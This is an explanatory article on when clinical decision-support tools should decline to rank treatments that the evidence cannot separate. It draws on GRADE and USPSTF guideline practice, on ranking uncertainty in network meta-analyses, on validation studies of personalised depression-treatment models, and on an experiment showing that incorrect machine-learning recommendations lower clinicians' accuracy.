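# When clinical AI should decline to choose between treatments that the evidence cannot rank

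## What does it mean that the evidence cannot rank the treatments?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient information or advice about a particular patient's care. Much of it does small jobs, such as warning that two drugs interact, but some of it compares treatments. A statistical model fitted to past patients' records may predict how a new patient would do on each of two antidepressants, or a language model may answer a doctor's question about which blood thinner to prescribe. If one treatment is better for the patient by enough to matter, a tool that names it is useful. But quite often nobody knows whether one treatment is that much better, and sometimes doctors know that neither is.

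When the evidence cannot rank the treatments, a tool can abstain, which means it recommends no single treatment, whatever other information it gives. Deferral is abstention that passes the choice to a named person or to a default procedure. Abstention guards against premature ranking, which is presenting one treatment as better when the evidence does not support that order. Evidence can fail to support an order in several ways, which call for different responses.

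### Differences, and differences worth having

The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between two treatments across a whole population. The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean difference among patients who share given characteristics, such as women over 70 with weak kidneys. Klein, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials*, write the average effect as E[Y¹ − Y⁰] and the conditional one as E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | x], where Y¹ and Y⁰ are the outcomes a patient would have on each treatment, E is the mean, and x is the patient's recorded characteristics. Researchers cannot observe both outcomes in the same patient at once, so they can only estimate these effects by comparing groups. A treatment rule, which machine-learning papers call a policy, assigns a treatment to each x. Tailoring that choice to the patient requires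 conditional effects, but trials measure the average effect best.

Every estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved it. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals would contain the true difference. A result is statistically significant at the 5% level when this interval excludes zero, but that doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. Judging that also requires the smallest worthwhile difference, which is the smallest difference in outcome that would justify preferring one treatment, given its burdens. Setting it is a judgement, and patients may differ over it. If A is a daily tablet and B a weekly infusion in hospital, B should work considerably better than A to be worth choosing.

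Suppose the smallest worthwhile difference is 3 percentage points in either direction, so that a treatment that helps 53 patients in 100 is just worth preferring to one that helps 50. Five studies might then have the following results.

| Estimated difference, A minus B (points) | 95% interval | Position of the interval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 to 2 | includes zero, stays between −3 and 3 | near-equivalent |
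| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | above zero, stays below 3 | near-equivalent |
| 2 | −6 to 10 | runs past both −3 and 3 | unresolved |
| 5 | 1 to 9 | above zero, straddles 3 | A better by an uncertain amount |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | wholly above 3 | A clearly better |

Two treatments are near-equivalent when the data show that the difference between them is too small to be worthwhile. The comparison is unresolved when the data are consistent with either treatment being better by a worthwhile amount.

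The estimate of 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) is the one that misleads people. It is statistically significant, and its p-value of roughly 0.003 is stronger evidence against "no difference at all" than the p-value of about 0.014 for the estimate of 5 (1 to 9). But its whole interval lies below 3, which is fairly firm evidence that A is better by too little to justify preferring it.

The opposite mistake is to read 2 (−6 to 10) as "no difference found", like the result of 0.5, because both intervals include zero. With an interval this wide, A might be 10 points better or 6 points worse. Of the statements on guideline writing compared in *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development*, SUPPORT has the clearest warning against taking inconclusive results for evidence of no effect.

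These classifications depend on the threshold as well as the data. At a threshold of 2 points, the 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) result becomes "better by an uncertain amount"; at 5 points, so does the 6 (4 to 8) result. The labels also don't cover every result. An interval from −1 to 5, for example, rules out a worthwhile advantage for B but not for A. Regret is the outcome lost by not making the best available choice. Choosing A here carries little regret, at most one point if the interval contains the true difference.

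### Four reasons for having no ranking

The evidence may be unable to rank treatments because the difference between them is known to be small, the data are imprecise, the data may be biased, or different treatments do better on different outcomes.

Where good data show that treatments differ little on the main outcome, another trial would only confirm this, and the choice has to rest on something else, such as side effects, price or convenience. Those factors can still support a firm recommendation, so near-equivalence does not always call for abstention. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system for rating medical evidence and turning it into recommendations, and its handbook gives the example of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Good evidence shows that several kinds of drug work equally well, but weaker evidence points to more harm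 from two of them, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers. On that basis, the handbook accepts a strong recommendation for labetalol and nifedipine instead.

When data are imprecise, more patients would help. Often the shortage is only in some groups, so a trial may estimate the average effect precisely but leave the effect in those groups very uncertain. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a trial that yields confident estimates for a majority group but very uncertain ones for minority groups, which makes the resulting treatment rule uncertain. One of their cases is warfarin, an anticoagulant whose correct dose varies greatly from person to person. Researchers tested dosing algorithms mainly in White and Asian patients, and genetic differences that influence the response make those results less applicable to many other populations. Even a narrow published interval may not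 apply to a patient from one of those populations.

Bias in general causes the same kind of problem. Suppose the 6 (4 to 8) in the table came from hospital records rather than a randomised trial, and doctors had tended to give A to fitter patients. If fitness accounts for all 6 points, the corrected comparison is 0 (−2 to 2), and "clearly better" becomes near-equivalence. When nobody recorded fitness, this is hidden confounding (unrecorded differences between patients that affect both the treatment they received and their outcome), and more records of the same kind only narrow the interval around the wrong number. GRADE panels can lower their rating of evidence for five reasons: study limitations, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. An ordinary confidence interval reflects imprecision and very little of the other four.

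Sometimes the evidence on every outcome is good enough but still cannot rank two treatments, because each is better on a different outcome. In kidney transplant recipients, tacrolimus gives better graft survival than cyclosporine but causes more diabetes. The GRADE handbook gives a starker example in thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disorder. An adult patient can have a cell transplant, with a possible cure and a 33% risk of early death, or continue with transfusions and iron-removing drugs, with continued illness and an uncertain outlook. According to the handbook, a panel may well decide that the only sensible recommendation is a discussion between patient and physician. A larger trial would not change that, because it could not show which risks this patient would rather take.

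More than one of these reasons can apply to a single comparison. Knowing which ones apply still helps, because a clinician who reads only "uncertain" cannot tell whether to ask the patient, look for a better study or prescribe the cheaper drug.

### Why close calls are common

Small differences take very large trials to detect. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, give the standard approximation for a two-sided test: the true effect must lie about z(α/2) + z(β) standard errors from zero, where α is the false-positive rate and β the chance of missing a real effect. At the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, that comes to 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802. With n patients in each arm and a response rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n), or √(0.5 / n). Setting 2.802 standard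 errors equal to 3 percentage points gives

n = 0.5 × (2.802 / 0.03)² ≈ 4,360 patients per arm,

or about 8,700 in all. Because the difference enters as a square, detecting 1.5 points would take four times as many. A trial with 300 patients per arm would detect a true 3-point difference only about one time in nine. Its interval would reach 8 points either side of the estimate, which is the width of the unresolved case in the table.

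Even the trial with 4,360 patients per arm has an interval that extends about 2.1 points each way. An estimate of 3 points would have an interval of 0.9 to 5.1, which shows that A is better, but by an uncertain amount. To show near-equivalence, the estimate would have to fall within 0.9 points of zero. If the investigators split their patients into ten equal groups by age and illness, each group's interval widens to about 6.6 points each way, and any group whose estimate lies within 3.6 points of zero is unresolved. These wider intervals apply when a tool uses such a trial to give individual advice.

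The record of completed trials loosely fits this picture. Almudevar and Almudevar cite a figure of about 30% positive results for trials by SWOG, an American cancer research group, and a review of randomised trials that estimated a 50–60% chance that a new treatment beats the standard one. Neither figure directly measures how often treatments are nearly equivalent, since a trial that is not positive may have found the new treatment worse, found it nearly equivalent, or been inconclusive. But the figures suggest that the people who design trials, who presumably back treatments they think promising, predict the winner little better than chance.

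### Whose uncertainty counts

Medical ethicists call not knowing which treatment is better "equipoise", and they have long argued about who has to be in doubt. The argument began with clinical trials, because a doctor who knows that treatment B is better should not let chance assign a patient to treatment A. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) distinguished two versions of equipoise. Theoretical equipoise exists when the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced. Freedman thought this condition hopelessly fragile, "balanced on a knife's edge", because a hunch can upset it, and the first pair of patients in a trial upsets it as much as the last. It also suits questions about a single outcome, such as which drug lowers fever more, whereas most clinical choices involve effectiveness, side effects and other considerations.

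His replacement, clinical equipoise, is uncertainty among informed experts, who have no consensus about which treatment is better. Some clinicians favour A and others B, and each side recognises that the other has evidence. An individual investigator may hold a firm preference throughout. Equipoise ends when the evidence is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the treatment that did worse.

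The older notion of equipoise, as uncertainty in the individual investigator's mind, persists. Almost forty years after Freedman's paper, Almudevar and Almudevar quote the opening sentence of its abstract as his "clinical equipoise", but that sentence describes the older requirement, which he went on to replace. London (2020) argues that any framework built on one person's uncertainty has a basic flaw, and that critics who dismiss equipoise altogether wrongly assume every version is built that way. Some of those critics hold that Freedman's version also fails to address the fundamental problem of research on humans, but London thinks they are mistaken.

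The distinction also applies to software. A model's predictions for two treatments will hardly ever be identical, so a tool that abstained only at an exact tie (roughly, theoretical equipoise) would almost never abstain. Clinical equipoise is a better guide but still an imperfect one, because it describes experts rather than data. Experts may agree out of habit about a comparison that the data leave unresolved, or disagree even when the data are precise because some of them weigh strokes more heavily than bleeding.

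### How guideline panels abstain

Panels that write clinical guidelines face the same problem in public, and they have written down what to do about it. Under GRADE, as the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* sets out, a recommendation has one of two directions, for or against, and one of two strengths, strong or conditional (also called weak). It is strong when the panel is confident that the desirable effects outweigh the undesirable ones, or the reverse. It is conditional when one side probably outweighs the other but appreciable uncertainty remains. Four factors decide the strength:

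- the balance between desirable and undesirable outcomes
- confidence in the estimates of effect
- confidence in what patients value, and how much their values vary
- the resources that the treatment consumes

A conditional recommendation is closer to a ranking than to an abstention, because it still names a preferred option. According to the handbook, most patients would want the suggested course but many would not, doctors will spend longer helping each patient decide, and a decision aid may be useful. Health officials may treat adherence to a strong recommendation as a mark of quality, but for a conditional one they should check only that the doctor and patient deliberated properly. Some panels also word a recommendation to suggest either the intervention or the comparison, which leaves the two unranked.

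Under GRADE, a panel has two other options. It may recommend a treatment only within research if the evidence so far cannot support a decision, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the research would be worth its cost. It may also make no recommendation, for any of three reasons. The first is that confidence in the effects is so low that a recommendation would be speculation. The second is that the trade-offs are so close, with values and costs unknown or too variable, that the panel cannot settle on a direction. The third is that the options have such different bad consequences that it makes little sense to speak of a typical patient's preferences, as with the thalassaemia transplant. A panel that makes no recommendation should specify its reason. *The Semmelweis Framework*, a 2026 proposal for writing guidelines, also requires this.

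GRADE discourages panels from declining to make a recommendation. Its handbook urges them to deal with their discomfort and recommend something even when confidence is low or the benefits and harms are closely balanced, on the grounds that a working clinician will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as the panel has. Neumann and Schünemann say more bluntly that panels must make recommendations, and that a conditional one based on sparse evidence does not hinder further research.

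The US Preventive Services Task Force, which evaluates screening and other services for people without symptoms, uses a different threshold. Under its procedure manual, it grades a service on the size of the net benefit and its certainty about that size. With high certainty, a substantial benefit gets an A, a moderate one a B and a small one a C, while zero or negative benefit gets a D, a recommendation against the service. With moderate certainty, the highest possible grade is B. With low certainty, the Task Force gives no grade, however large the benefit looks. Instead, it issues an "I" (for "insufficient") statement, which means that evidence is lacking, of poor quality or conflicting, so nobody can determine the balance of benefits and harms.

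The manual thus separates a C from an I much as the table above separates near-equivalent from unresolved. A C means at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small, and clinicians are advised to offer the service selectively, according to the patient's circumstances and preferences. An I means that the balance of benefits and harms is unknown. The US National Institutes of Health's list, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, includes ultrasound screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm in women aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (2023) reminds family doctors that an I is not advice against the service, and other organisations often recommend services that the Task Force has marked I.

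Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues, writing for the Task Force in 2009, reported that some doctors called the earlier wording of these statements "useless" or "worse than useless". At a workshop in 2005, the Task Force considered whether to "nuance the I" by adding a lean for or against the service. It decided not to, because clinicians would then routinely offer services without even moderate certainty of a net benefit, and might do harm overall. Instead, it chose to supply information on four things: the suffering the service might prevent, the harm it might do, the money and clinician's time it would take, and current practice. For skin cancer screening, a doctor might read this information and decide against routine inspection because the time could go to a talk about smoking, but still decide to inspect the skin of a patient with years of strong sun exposure.

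This describes how the Task Force has worked in the past. *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul* (Luhby, 2026) reported that by May 2026 it had not met for over a year, half of its 16 seats were empty, and the US health secretary had removed its chair and vice chair. In September the secretary named eight new members, according to KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*.

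GRADE and the Task Force disagree about how often a panel should decline to make a recommendation. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* reports broad agreement that every panel should have that option. Those who would use it less argue that doctors need guidance whatever the quality of the evidence, while those who would use it more point to the substantial risk that a panel recommending on very weak evidence is wrong. Petitti and colleagues hypothesized that the Task Force could hold back more because preventive care goes to healthy people, so not offering a service is a perfectly acceptable default when nobody can show a net benefit. Someone who is already ill has to decide whether to take a treatment, and going without is one of the choices. A tool that compares two drugs for a sick patient is in this harder position, because if it abstains, somebody still has to choose one of the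 drugs or neither.

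## How do tools come to rank treatments that the data cannot separate?

A tool can rank treatments prematurely even when its arithmetic is correct. If it sorts estimates of how well ten treatments work, one will come first whether or not the treatments differ. This is still true when the estimates come from pooling more trials or from fitting a model to each patient's characteristics.

### The top of a noisy list

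Suppose ten treatments each help exactly 50 patients in 100, and a separate study of each gives an estimate with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the top-ranked treatment will seem to help about 53.1 patients in 100. The bottom-ranked treatment will seem to help about 46.9. This gap of about 6 points is due entirely to chance, yet it is twice the smallest worthwhile difference in the earlier table. If researchers repeated the ten studies, the same treatment would have a one in ten chance of ranking first again.

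The top estimate tends to be too high, an excess that statisticians call the winner's curse. It grows with the number of candidates, from 1.1 points for two equal treatments to 3.8 for twenty-one. Bigger studies reduce it, since four times as many patients halve the standard error. But equal treatments still come out in some order, however many patients take part.

Even if one of the ten treatments has a small real advantage of 2 points over the other nine, it ranks first only about one time in three. The rest of the time, a worse treatment ranks first, usually with an estimate that makes it look better than it is.

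Analysts can correct the top-ranked treatment's inflated estimate by shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average, and by more when the estimates are noisy. If all ten estimates are equally precise, shrinkage moves them closer together without changing their order, so a tool that displays only the order shows the same ranking before and after the correction.

### Rankings from networks of trials

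More than twenty antidepressants are in use, and no trial compares them all. Network meta-analysis therefore combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. If A beats placebo by 6 points in some trials and B beats placebo by 4 in others, then A is estimated indirectly to beat B by 2. This estimate carries the errors of both comparisons, so if each has a standard error of 1.5, the estimate's is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, and its 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to 6.2. The subtraction also assumes that the two sets of trials were alike in whatever influences the drugs' effects. Where some trials compare A with B directly, the analysis averages the direct and indirect estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

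A network of 21 drugs contains 210 pairs, so authors often reduce the results to one score per drug. A common choice is the surface under the cumulative ranking curve, or SUCRA. The analyst simulates many sets of true effects that are consistent with the data, ranks the treatments in each set, and records how often each treatment takes each place. For K treatments,

SUCRA = (K − mean rank) / (K − 1).

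A treatment that is certainly best scores 100%, and one that is certainly worst scores 0%. The score also equals the treatment's average chance of beating each of its rivals, and it takes no account of how much the treatment wins by. With only two treatments, it is simply the chance that A is better at all. Applied to the five invented results from the earlier table, and treating every possible difference as equally plausible beforehand, it gives these values:

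| Estimated difference, A minus B (95% interval) | Classification | SUCRA of A | Chance that A is better by more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1 to 2) | near-equivalent | 74% | under 1% |
| 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | near-equivalent | 99.8% | under 1% |
| 2 (−6 to 10) | unresolved | 69% | 40% |
| 5 (1 to 9) | A better by an uncertain amount | 99% | 84% |
| 6 (4 to 8) | A clearly better | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

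The results of 0.5 and 2 have similar SUCRAs despite their different classifications, and SUCRA puts the result of 1.5 slightly ahead of the result of 5, as the p-values did. The last column separates these cases, but somebody has to choose the smallest worthwhile difference to calculate it, a choice authors can avoid by using SUCRA.

Published rankings are often very uncertain, even if we accept the assumptions behind them. *Uncertainty in Treatment Rankings* (Trinquart, Attiche and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 58 networks of trials covering 404 treatments and put an interval around each treatment's SUCRA, a ranking score from 0% to 100%. The median interval was 65 percentage points wide. In 28% of the networks, the top-ranked treatment had at least a 50% chance of not being the best. In 90% of the comparisons between the first- and second-ranked treatments, the data showed no clear difference.

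*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018), the best-known network in psychiatry, combined 522 trials of 116,477 patients, far more data than most networks have. All 21 drugs did better than placebo. The odds ratio for response (the odds of responding on the drug divided by the odds on placebo) ranged from 1.37 for reboxetine to 2.13 for amitriptyline. If 35% of patients respond to placebo, about 42% would respond to reboxetine and 53% to amitriptyline, a difference many patients would care about.

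The order in the middle of the list means very little. Escitalopram, sertraline, vortioxetine and agomelatine had odds ratios between 1.65 and 1.68, so at the same placebo rate about 47% of patients would respond to each, and the rates would differ by less than half a percentage point. Sertraline's interval, 1.49 to 1.87, contains all four estimates. The order also depends on the outcome measured. Amitriptyline had the highest estimate for response but was among the drugs with the highest dropout rates. The paper's summary describes groups of more and less effective drugs, which its data support better than a ranking from 1 to 21.

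In *Precision of Treatment Hierarchy*, Wigle, Béliveau and colleagues (2025) try to measure how certain a whole hierarchy is by dividing the variance of the SUCRAs by the largest variance they could have. The result is 0 when every treatment has the same score and 1 when every place is certain. For the invented result of 2 (−6 to 10), it is 0.14, which correctly warns that the order is uncertain. For 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5), it is 0.99, because the order is nearly certain even though the difference is too small to matter. The measure therefore guards against unresolved comparisons but not against near-equivalent ones.

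### Why personalisation may not rescue the ranking

Some patients may do better on one treatment and some on another, even when the average effects are similar. A tool might then find a clearly better treatment for each patient even though there is none overall. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes PETRUSHKA, a tool that ranks antidepressants for each patient based on their characteristics and preferences. But differences in treatment effects between patients are harder to estimate than average effects.

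Suppose a trial estimates the overall effect of A against B with variance V. If the investigators split the patients into two equal halves, say younger and older, the estimate from each half has variance 2V because it uses half the data. The difference between the two estimates has variance 2V + 2V = 4V, so its standard error is twice that of the overall estimate. The trial described earlier, with 4,360 patients per arm, estimates the overall effect to within about 2.1 points, but the difference between the effects in younger and older patients only to within about 4.2.

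To detect a 3-point difference between the halves with the same 80% power, the investigators would need about 17,400 patients per arm. To detect half that difference, they would need nearly 70,000. These figures assume one characteristic, chosen in advance, that divides the patients evenly. A model that searches through dozens of characteristics is again subject to the winner's curse, because it selects characteristics partly on the basis of chance errors that make them seem to matter more.

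Varying the advice from patient to patient is justified only if the better treatment also varies. If A is 3 points better on average, the effects in two equal halves of the patients must differ by more than 6 points before B is better for either half. When the treatments are equal on average, any real difference between the halves makes each treatment better for one of them, but noise alone can also change the recommendation. Even if the treatments were equal for every patient, a model's estimates of the difference between them would scatter around zero, and a rule that recommends A above zero and B below it would give each treatment to many patients because of noise.

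### Twenty-two methods, the same patients

In *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules*, Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023) compared the rules that 22 common methods learned from the same data. Using two large randomised trials, they trained each method on about two-thirds of the data and tested its rule on patients from other centres. Most of the methods estimate each patient's benefit and recommend treatment if the estimate is above zero. The others learn whom to treat without estimating benefit.

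Rules for deciding who should have aspirin in the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, recommended it to between 11% and 90% of patients, depending on the method used to create the rule. A good outcome meant being alive and independent after six months. An estimated 40.0% of patients would have had a good outcome under the rule that treated 11% of them, and almost the same share, 39.9%, under one that treated 90%. The estimates were 39.6% if everyone had aspirin and 38.0% if no one did, each with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

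Closely related methods mostly chose the same patients, but rules from different families were almost uncorrelated. Bouvier and colleagues found no significant sign that aspirin's effect varied with patients' recorded characteristics. Interactions between treatment and characteristics supplied only 0.7% of the predictive information, so the methods had very little variation in its effect to detect. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, write that such conflicts between rules often arise when treatments have statistically indistinguishable outcomes or no effect.

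The other trial, CRASH-3, tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 9,072 patients with head injuries. One method recommended the drug to everyone and another to no one. Two methods, A-learning and the modified covariate method, scored about 0.72 at distinguishing patients who benefited from patients who did not, where 0.5 is chance. The others scored close to 0.5. The two methods mainly recommended the drug for patients with moderate coma scores and reactive pupils, in line with what the trial's investigators had found. They are nearly the same mathematically, so their results are closer to one success than two, but they suggest a real pattern that the other 20 methods missed.

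Disagreement between methods is therefore a warning that the data may not separate the treatments, though it doesn't prove that the treatments are equivalent. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar methods trained on the same patients can pick up the same noise. Trying a rule on patients from somewhere else is a better test.

### Personalised models for depression, tested elsewhere

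LoParo, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction of individual patient outcomes to psychotherapy vs medication for major depression* that antidepressants and established psychotherapies work about equally well on average, but that patients vary widely in how they respond. Researchers have therefore tried repeatedly to predict which patients will do better on which treatment.

DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014) introduced an influential method in *The Personalized Advantage Index*. They used a trial that gave antidepressants to 104 patients and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to 50. For each patient, they predicted a final depression score under each treatment, using models fitted without that patient's data. The index is the difference between the two predictions. It was based on five patient characteristics, including marital status, employment and previous drug treatment.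 For 60% of the patients, the predicted scores differed by at least 3 points. Even a trial of thousands measures differences between groups poorly, so 154 patients are very few for predicting which treatment will work better for each person.

Van Bronswijk, Bruijniks and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-trial prediction in psychotherapy*, tested the same kind of index across two Dutch trials that compared CBT with interpersonal therapy, with 151 and 200 patients. They built a model in each trial and compared patients who happened to receive the indicated therapy with those who received the other one. Within the trials, patients who received the indicated therapy did better by 0.57 and 0.20 standard deviations, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. When they applied each model to the other trial, the differences were 0.16 and 0.27, and neither was significant. Samples of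 this size leave an interval of roughly 0.3 either side of each estimate, so the index may still have some value, but the 0.57 looks like an overestimate.

*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, found that only seven of the studies it covered had tested a model on independent data or at other sites.

### Predicting recovery is not choosing a treatment

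A model may pass external validation and still not help in choosing between treatments. Imagine that employed patients improve by 8 points on either treatment and unemployed patients by 4. A model that uses employment status will predict outcomes well in any clinic, but it gives no reason to prefer either treatment. Researchers call a characteristic like employment status prognostic. To guide a choice, a characteristic has to predict the difference in outcome between the treatments.

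A model published in November 2025 shows how easily predicting who will improve gets mixed up with predicting who will respond to a particular treatment. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication*, followed 776 people who received internet CBT and 107 who took antidepressants, and trained a model to predict improvement after four weeks of the therapy. The model explained 18.8% of the variation in improvement among therapy patients held out of training and 17.9% among patients on medication, so it was mostly predicting who gets better on either treatment.

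Some patients in each group were also receiving the other treatment, which would obscure any difference between the two. When the researchers retrained the model on 181 people who had only the therapy, the gap widened, to 19.3% for therapy and 10.8% for medication. But the medication figure is based on 71 patients, so chance could move it by several points, and the treatments were not randomly assigned. Even so, Trinity College Dublin's *Machine learning could help predict how people with depression respond to treatment* (2026) presented the model as a possible way to identify patients more likely to improve with digital CBT than with medication.

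A trial of biological markers had a similar outcome. Researchers used algorithms from an earlier study, based on brain scans, cognitive tests and clinical details, to assign patients an antidepressant, sertraline or bupropion, that either matched their profile or did not. According to Technology Networks' *Biomarkers May Guide Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, 71.4% of patients with favourable markers for both drugs responded, against 42.8% of those with favourable markers for neither. But patients on the matching drug did not do significantly better than patients on the other one. The researchers think the trial was too small to show the difference, and they may be right. So far, there is some evidence that the markers can help identify patients who will respond, but no clear evidence that they can help choose between the drugs.

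The same distinction matters for newer tools that choose between CBT and medication. LoParo and colleagues report validating their treatment recommendation tool in an independent sample, and Bondaruk (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Help Match Patients With Depression*, announced another externally validated tool for the same choice. "Externally validated" may mean that predicted and actual recovery agreed in new patients, or that new patients did better on the treatment the tool indicated, and only the second finding supports a ranking.

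### Differences that did hold up

Some differences in how much patients benefit from a treatment have held up in trials other than the ones used to find them. In *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026) used five randomised trials with 1,589 participants. They built a model to predict how much patients benefit from internet CBT compared with usual care, using two of the trials, and tested it in the other three, one of which used a sham program as its control. People with more severe depression gained more from the therapy. Each extra point on a 27-point symptom scale at the start added about 0.16 points of benefit (0.06 to 0.25), so someone who started 10 points worse off would gain about 1.6 points more. Several earlier studies had found the same pattern.

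In all three outside trials, observed benefit rose with the model's predictions, though very imprecisely. The quarter of patients with the highest predicted benefit gained more from the therapy than the quarter with the lowest, by 1.2, 2.3 and 4.4 points, but only the last difference had an interval that excluded zero. Even the lowest quarter did better with the therapy than without it, so the same option was better for every group. Schefft and colleagues calculated that withholding the therapy from the lowest quarter would make average outcomes no better, and mostly worse, than giving it to everyone.

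The most encouraging result for choosing between two active treatments comes from routine care. In *Targeted Prescription of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Versus Person-Centered Counseling for Depression*, Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne (2020) studied 1,435 patients of one service in the north of England, where the two therapies had similar success rates overall. They trained a model on 1,085 patients and tested it on the other 350. For 238 of those 350 (68%), the model indicated neither therapy. Of the remaining 112, 64 had received the indicated therapy and 48 had received the other one. Symptoms improved reliably to below the cut-off for depression in 40 of the 64 (62.5%) and 20 of the 48 (41.7%).

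A difference of 21 points is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.03, and if two fewer of those 40 patients had improved, it would have been about 0.06. The patients and their clinicians had chosen the therapies together, so hidden confounding could explain part of the gap even though the researchers matched the groups on recorded characteristics. All the patients came from the same service, so it is still unknown whether the model works elsewhere.

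The 68% figure follows largely from the cut-off used to produce it. Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne indicated a therapy only when a patient's predicted advantage lay more than one standard deviation from the average, and about 68% of values in a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many patients really have no better option.

A model that is uninformative for most patients may still be useful for those with the largest predicted advantage. *Applying precision methods to treatment selection*, which compares CBT with person-centred experiential therapy, reports results consistent with this. It tested a model that used only routinely collected data. In the test sample, the difference between patients who had the indicated therapy and those who had the other was small, at 0.21 standard deviations, and its interval just reached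 zero. Among the patients with the strongest predicted match, the difference was 0.38 (0.11 to 0.64).

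## If two treatments look equal, what is lost by picking one?

A simple argument against abstention is that if two treatments do equally well on the outcome that matters, the patient loses nothing whichever one a tool names. Somebody has to prescribe something, and a tool that abstains only leaves the same arbitrary choice to a busy clinician. So the argument goes that the tool might as well name one, perhaps the cheaper.

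Almost nothing is lost if the treatments are nearly equivalent, because the worse one falls short by less than the smallest worthwhile difference. Picking one is riskier when the comparison is unresolved, since the wrong choice in the earlier example could make the outcome 6 or even 10 points worse. But abstaining doesn't remove that risk, because the patient still ends up on A or B. Abstaining is worthwhile only if people choose better, or learn more from the choice, when the tool doesn't name a treatment.

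### Outcomes the model leaves out

Treatments that are equal on the measured outcome may not be equal for the patient. The economist Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives the example of warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Trials usually treat stroke as the primary outcome and major bleeding as secondary, although doctors warn patients strongly about bleeding. A patient on warfarin may have a stroke, a major bleed, both or neither. Manski would weight the probability of each of these four outcomes by how good or bad it would be for the patient, then compare treatments by their totals.

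Another of Manski's examples is a melanoma trial called MSLT-II, which compared removing patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them. Removal can cause lymphoedema, a swelling of the limbs, which he and his co-author Tetenov counted as a loss of one-fifth of the value of surviving. If survival were equal and a quarter of the patients who had the operation developed lymphoedema, the operation would be worse by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. That equals the 5-point survival difference that the trial's investigators considered clinically meaningful. For a patient who minded the swelling a tenth as much, the loss would be only half a point.

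If all patients minded lymphoedema equally, the tool's designers could add it to the model, and the tool could name the better treatment. The case for abstaining is stronger when patients differ in how much they mind it and the tool doesn't ask them what they care about.

### What the clinician knows

A clinician may know that the patient did badly on A ten years ago, or cannot get to the hospital for B. Let Δ be the true difference between the treatments and p the chance that the clinician picks the better one. On average, the clinician's choice beats a coin toss by (p − ½)Δ, and does worse than a coin toss if p is below one half. At p = 0.6, the gain is 0.2 points when the treatments differ by 2, and 0.8 points when they differ by 8. So the clinician's knowledge adds little on the measured outcome when the treatments are near-equivalent, and may add more when the comparison is unresolved.

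If patients and clinicians can easily ignore a recommendation, neither the patient's values nor the clinician's knowledge is a reason for the AI to abstain, because they can disagree and choose the other treatment. The case for abstaining therefore depends largely on how strongly a recommendation steers the choice.

### An experiment with antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation. In the other 12, the screen showed a recommended drug at the top of a list of five. This was presented as the output of a machine-learning model, but the researchers had written it. They recommended a drug that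 experts considered a best choice for that patient in two-thirds of these scenarios, and a poor choice in the rest.

The experts were five psychopharmacologists who had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. A clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs the clinician chose.

| Recommendation | Mean accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 (0.333–0.381) |
| Correct | 0.384 (0.365–0.403) |
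| Incorrect | 0.299 (0.275–0.322) |

Incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy significantly, while the gain from correct ones could easily be due to chance. Taking the estimates at face value, a correct recommendation raised accuracy by 0.027 and an incorrect one lowered it by 0.058, so recommendations of this kind would have to be right about 68% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. The simulated model was right 67% of the time, and clinicians' accuracy with it was 0.356, almost the same as without it. Explanations didn't prevent the harm from incorrect recommendations, and accuracy fell to 0.262 when the explanation for an incorrect drug listed four features of the patient's history. Clinicians' confidence stayed at about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 5 whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent.

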